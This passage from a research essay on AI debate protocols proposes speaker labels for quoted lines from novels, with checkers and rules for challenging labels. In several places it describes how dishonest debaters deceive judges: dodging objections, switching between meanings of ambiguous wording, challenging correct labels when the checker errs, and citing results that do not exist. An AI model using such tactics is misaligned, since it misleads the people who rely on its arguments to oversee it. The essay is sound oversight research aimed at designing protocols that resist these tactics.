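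Models still make many mistakes about long texts, so a model that reads the whole book to check every label may get some wrong. *LongNovel* gave models sections of novels with summaries of up to about 1,500 words, and half of the summaries contained errors. With 100,000 tokens of text, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67%, GPT-5.2-chat 74% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 83%. Each score is the average of the share of faulty summaries that the model caught and the share of sound ones that it passed.

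Length doesn't explain all of the mistakes. The three models scored between 75% and 79% on texts of only 16,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-v4-flash did better on the longer texts. There were only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so its true score there could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. Stronger models have come out since, but some of the mistakes would worry anyone planning to use a model as a checker. Models sometimes reported an error and then offered a correction identical to the original sentence, or treated a change of wording as a change of meaning.

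Training on *LongNovel*'s examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens. A small model trained on voice labels might therefore be a better checker than a much larger one given only a description of the labels.

Checking one label should also be easier than checking a whole summary, particularly when the evidence is close to the quotation. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) asked models to verify readers' claims about 67 recently published novels. Each pair contained a true claim and a slightly different false one, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Models did much better on pairs that a single sentence could settle. These results are more than two years old, but that difference probably still matters. A model can check "he told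 the crew" from a short stretch of text, while a question about an unreliable narrator may depend on the whole book.

The pairs would also be a good way to test label checkers. Researchers could give a checker the same quotation twice, once with the right label and once with a wrong one. They would count only the pairs where it accepted the right label and rejected the wrong one, so a checker that approved everything would get no credit.

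If a label does depend on distant passages, selecting a few promising windows may not be enough. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions about novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English. When a novel fitted into a model's memory, the model scored 10.9 percentage points higher, on average, with the whole text than with the three 512-token passages most similar to the question. Letting the model search repeatedly for passages reduced the gap to 4.4 points. A label checker could also benefit from repeated searches, since there is often something specific to look for, such as the next mention of a character's name.

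With a famous book, the judge may have no reading to save because it already knows the plot. Du and colleagues threw out every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book, which removed most of the questions they had written. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that for some books, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, models often wrote better summaries from memory than from the full text. A test of voice labels should therefore use obscure or unpublished texts, because the judge may recognise Hamlet's lines without any label.

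### Ways to settle a dispute

The protocol above uses the simplest method, in which a checker reads the window and gives a ruling. This takes little work and will settle most disputes about ordinary dialogue. Its main weakness is that a single checker can be confidently wrong, and the judge has no way to tell.

When two readers disagree on a label, a third could help, as one did for Brei and colleagues' annotators, though their hardest cases took up to 20 minutes each. A person would be more useful in this role than another model, especially with both proposed labels side by side. *LongNovel* combined three models' verdicts by majority vote and did not do significantly better than the best single model, perhaps because the models found the same passages difficult. Two people who checked 204 of its test summaries, comparing faulty ones with sound ones, had an agreement score of 0.902 on which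 contained errors.

Another possibility is a smaller debate about the label. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules for this kind of debate, which they developed at OpenAI in late 2019. Each debater makes a short argument and then objects to parts of the other's. The debater who receives an objection can concede it, which adds it to the argument, or challenge it. If they challenge it, the next round is only about that objection. The debate continues until there are no more rounds or challenged objections, and whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate. In their example, a disagreement about how many prime numbers there are up to 20 narrows to how many there are between 5 and 10.

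Barnes and colleagues adopted this structure because dishonest debaters in free-form debates often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weakest claims. In the Tangier debate, Debater B similarly dismissed the meat research as an additional detail. In a round confined to the question "Who says the line about tourists?", that reply would have been irrelevant, and Debater A would have had more reason to look for Paul's frown.

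A round like this is short. Barnes and colleagues allow each debater 250 characters for an argument and 250 for objections, or about 170 words for both sides, which is less than half the length of a 500-token window. But the judge has to learn something from the exchange, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that a person is more likely to do so than a weak model. As with the automatic loss in school debate, one misread line shouldn't decide the whole debate, so the smaller debate should settle only the label.

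Barnes and colleagues also found that debaters could exploit ambiguous wording. A dishonest debater claims that X is true and that X proves Y, but X is true only in a sense that doesn't prove Y, and false in the sense that would. The debater switches between the two meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacks. One of their examples is the displacement of an iceberg containing an air bubble, where "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air.

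"They would drink tomorrow" lets a debater evade objections in the same way. If the opponent says the line proves nothing about what will happen, the debater treats it as the narrator's promise. If the opponent says the narrator never promised anything, the debater replies that Harlan certainly expected them to drink. A compulsory label makes the debater choose one meaning before the opponent objects.

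Barnes and colleagues' own solution is cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which has no access to what happened later, and show the judge the answer. This is awkward to arrange with people but easy with models. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP also includes problems where even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially long. Neither result helps when the text itself doesn't make clear who is speaking.

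Cross-examination could penalise a debater for honest uncertainty, because its opponent can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If an honest model would attribute the sentence to Harlan 90% of the time and to the narrator otherwise, ten independent attempts would include at least one "narrator" about 65% of the time. A commenter on *Writeup* similarly worries that two copies of an honest debater might answer obscure questions differently. Using a written label to commit the debater to an answer takes less effort, provided that "unclear" is one of the options.

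The last method is to leave the dispute open and give the quotation its weaker reading, the one that gives less support to the debater who quoted it. If the "yes" side quotes "They would drink tomorrow", the weaker reading is that somebody hopes to drink. If the question were whether Harlan believed his own promise, the weaker reading would be that the narrator is making a forecast, because that would not be evidence of Harlan's state of mind.

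This is the safest treatment for a sentence that nobody can assign, but if every challenge triggered it, an opponent could weaken any narration simply by objecting. The weaker reading should therefore apply only when the checker has looked at the evidence and answered "unclear".

### When a challenge pays

How often a debater challenges a label depends on what it can win or lose. Suppose a successful challenge gains *G* and a failed one loses *C*. These could be amounts of reward in training or extra words in the next round. If the challenge succeeds with probability *p*, its average payoff is

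*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*

which is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). With equal stakes, a debater should challenge only if it thinks the label is more likely wrong than right. If *C* is a quarter of *G*, a 20% chance of error is enough. If failure costs nothing, the debater should challenge everything.

These figures assume that the checker never makes mistakes. A checker with 89.3% accuracy would uphold some challenges to correct labels, so a debater could gain by challenging more often. When there are only two possible labels and *C* is a quarter of *G*, the threshold for challenging falls from a 20% chance that the label is wrong to about 12%. If *C* is less than about 12% of *G*, a debater gains on average by challenging even a label it knows is right. The risk is smaller with more possible speakers, because the checker would have to make the particular mistake that the challenger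 proposed.

Barnes and colleagues point out a related problem in their own rules. When the winner of the last round wins the whole debate, a debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. The formula gives the same answer, since that debater could gain 90 percentage points in its chance of winning and lose only 10. A debater with a 90% chance of winning should object only if it is more than 90% sure of success. The losing side, which will usually be the dishonest one if debate is working, would therefore raise most of the objections.

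Fixed stakes avoid this because they don't depend on who is ahead. Equal stakes are a reasonable starting point for disputes about dialogue, where debaters can usually find out who is speaking. But they may deter too many honest challenges to labels on free indirect discourse, where a careful reader might see only a 30% or 40% chance that the label is wrong. Researchers could lower the penalty for failed challenges to these labels, or apply no penalty when the checker answers "unclear".

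One commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a former debater who now works on AI debate, suggests letting either debater give up a little of its reward to get another round. Similarly, a challenger could give up *C* in advance and get it back if the checker agreed. The commenter also notes that debaters have no incentive to concede unless they get something for it. Losing *C* for a failed challenge would give them a reason to accept correct labels.

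If developers are not training the debater, a fixed allowance of two or three challenges would be more practical than rewards and charges. The debater would at least have instructions to save its challenges for the labels that mattered.

### Letting debaters find their own rules

Anthropic planned to do without most of this. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes a research plan that includes "No externally-imposed structure". Debaters would learn what convinces the judge, and the judge would learn from questions with known answers which kinds of argument to trust. The judge would consider the whole debate, without having to focus on a single disputed claim, and could leave it undecided if neither side was convincing.

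If voice labels help, a judge trained this way might learn to distrust a quotation whose speaker is unclear, and debaters would then start naming speakers without being told to. They might also find better habits than a designer would think of, such as quoting the line before the dialogue. Nobody would have to decide in advance how to label Swift's irony or Trisha's fallen tree.

In the first results, the judge's accuracy on 500 questions it had not seen in training rose modestly, from 73.1% to 77.7%, over 50 training steps. A judge that trained on the same questions but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could not have learned to challenge misleading quotations. Anthropic also imposed at least one rule about evidence from the start, by instructing the judge to trust only quotations that a program had verified.

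Later researchers have imposed other rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers training on feedback from AI judges, the judge's instructions for maths problems say to count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. The judge decides what counts as advanced, and the instructions warn that the debater may cite results that don't exist. Such a rule needs no separate checker, but the judge has to be able to recognise a violation. A judge that hasn't read the story can't recognise a wrong speaker label in the same way.

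David Africa, a former champion debater who commented on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, argues that extra rules can make a debate harder to analyse in theory and may weaken self-play, in which a model improves by arguing against itself. He therefore thinks any new role or rule needs a strong justification. He also says that human debaters learn to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them, and that something similar seems to happen in AI debate. The label "narrator report" could be misused in the same way if judges found it persuasive.

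The labelling protocol gives both debaters the same duties, so it should interfere with self-play less than a rule that gave them different ones. But it also adds the role of checker, and mistakes in the checker's rulings would cause errors in the training reward that a debater could learn to exploit.

Learned habits may not transfer, which is the bigger difficulty with relying on them. A judge trained on short stories might learn that dialogue is often misleading and then distrust the detective who solves the case. It would have learned little about essayists who quote their opponents. Anthropic used 1,586 training questions with known answers, and a hospital or court wanting to use debate on its own documents might have none. A written rule is available from the first debate, and a human judge can read it.

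### Showing the judge the surrounding text

It would be much simpler to show the judge the words on either side of the quotation, which the program could do because it has already found the quotation in the text. The Harlan passage is 35 words long, and anyone who reads all of it can see who says there is water and that the speaker hopes nobody will check, without a label, a challenge or a checker.

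If each of 12 quotations came with 100 words of context, the judge would read up to 1,200 words on top of the 900-word transcript. That total of 2,100 words is about 40% of the length of a story from Khan and colleagues' debates, and it would often be lower because overlapping passages need to appear only once. The Tangier exchange is about 90 words long, so a single passage could have shown the judge most or all of it, quite possibly including Paul's frown.

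Context also gives the judge information that a correct label leaves out. The label "Harlan, speaking to his crew" doesn't show that he is bluffing. With context, the judge also doesn't have to trust a checker. This helps with "They would drink tomorrow", because the judge can see for itself why the speaker is unclear.

However, the judge has to do more under this method. A person would probably notice "he told the crew", but a weak model might miss it. A debater could also choose a quotation mainly for the text around it, to show the judge extra persuasive material without using any of its own words. And 100 words will not include a rebuttal on the next page or the end of "Suzanne Delage", though a debater who challenges a label can quote such passages from anywhere in the text.

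Someone using debate to get the right answer has no reason to hide two sentences that would prevent a mistake. Researchers who want to measure how much debate helps might fairly object that showing the judge more of the text spoils the experiment, since the point was to give the debaters information that the judge lacked.

For short stories with ordinary dialogue, showing the context is probably better than checking every label. It uses fewer tokens than twelve 500-token windows and needs no new role. Labels are more useful when the judge can't take in much extra text, or when the words that identify the speaker are far from the quotation. The program could also combine the two methods by showing a few lines around every quotation, so that debaters would have to argue about the speaker only when those lines didn't make it clear.
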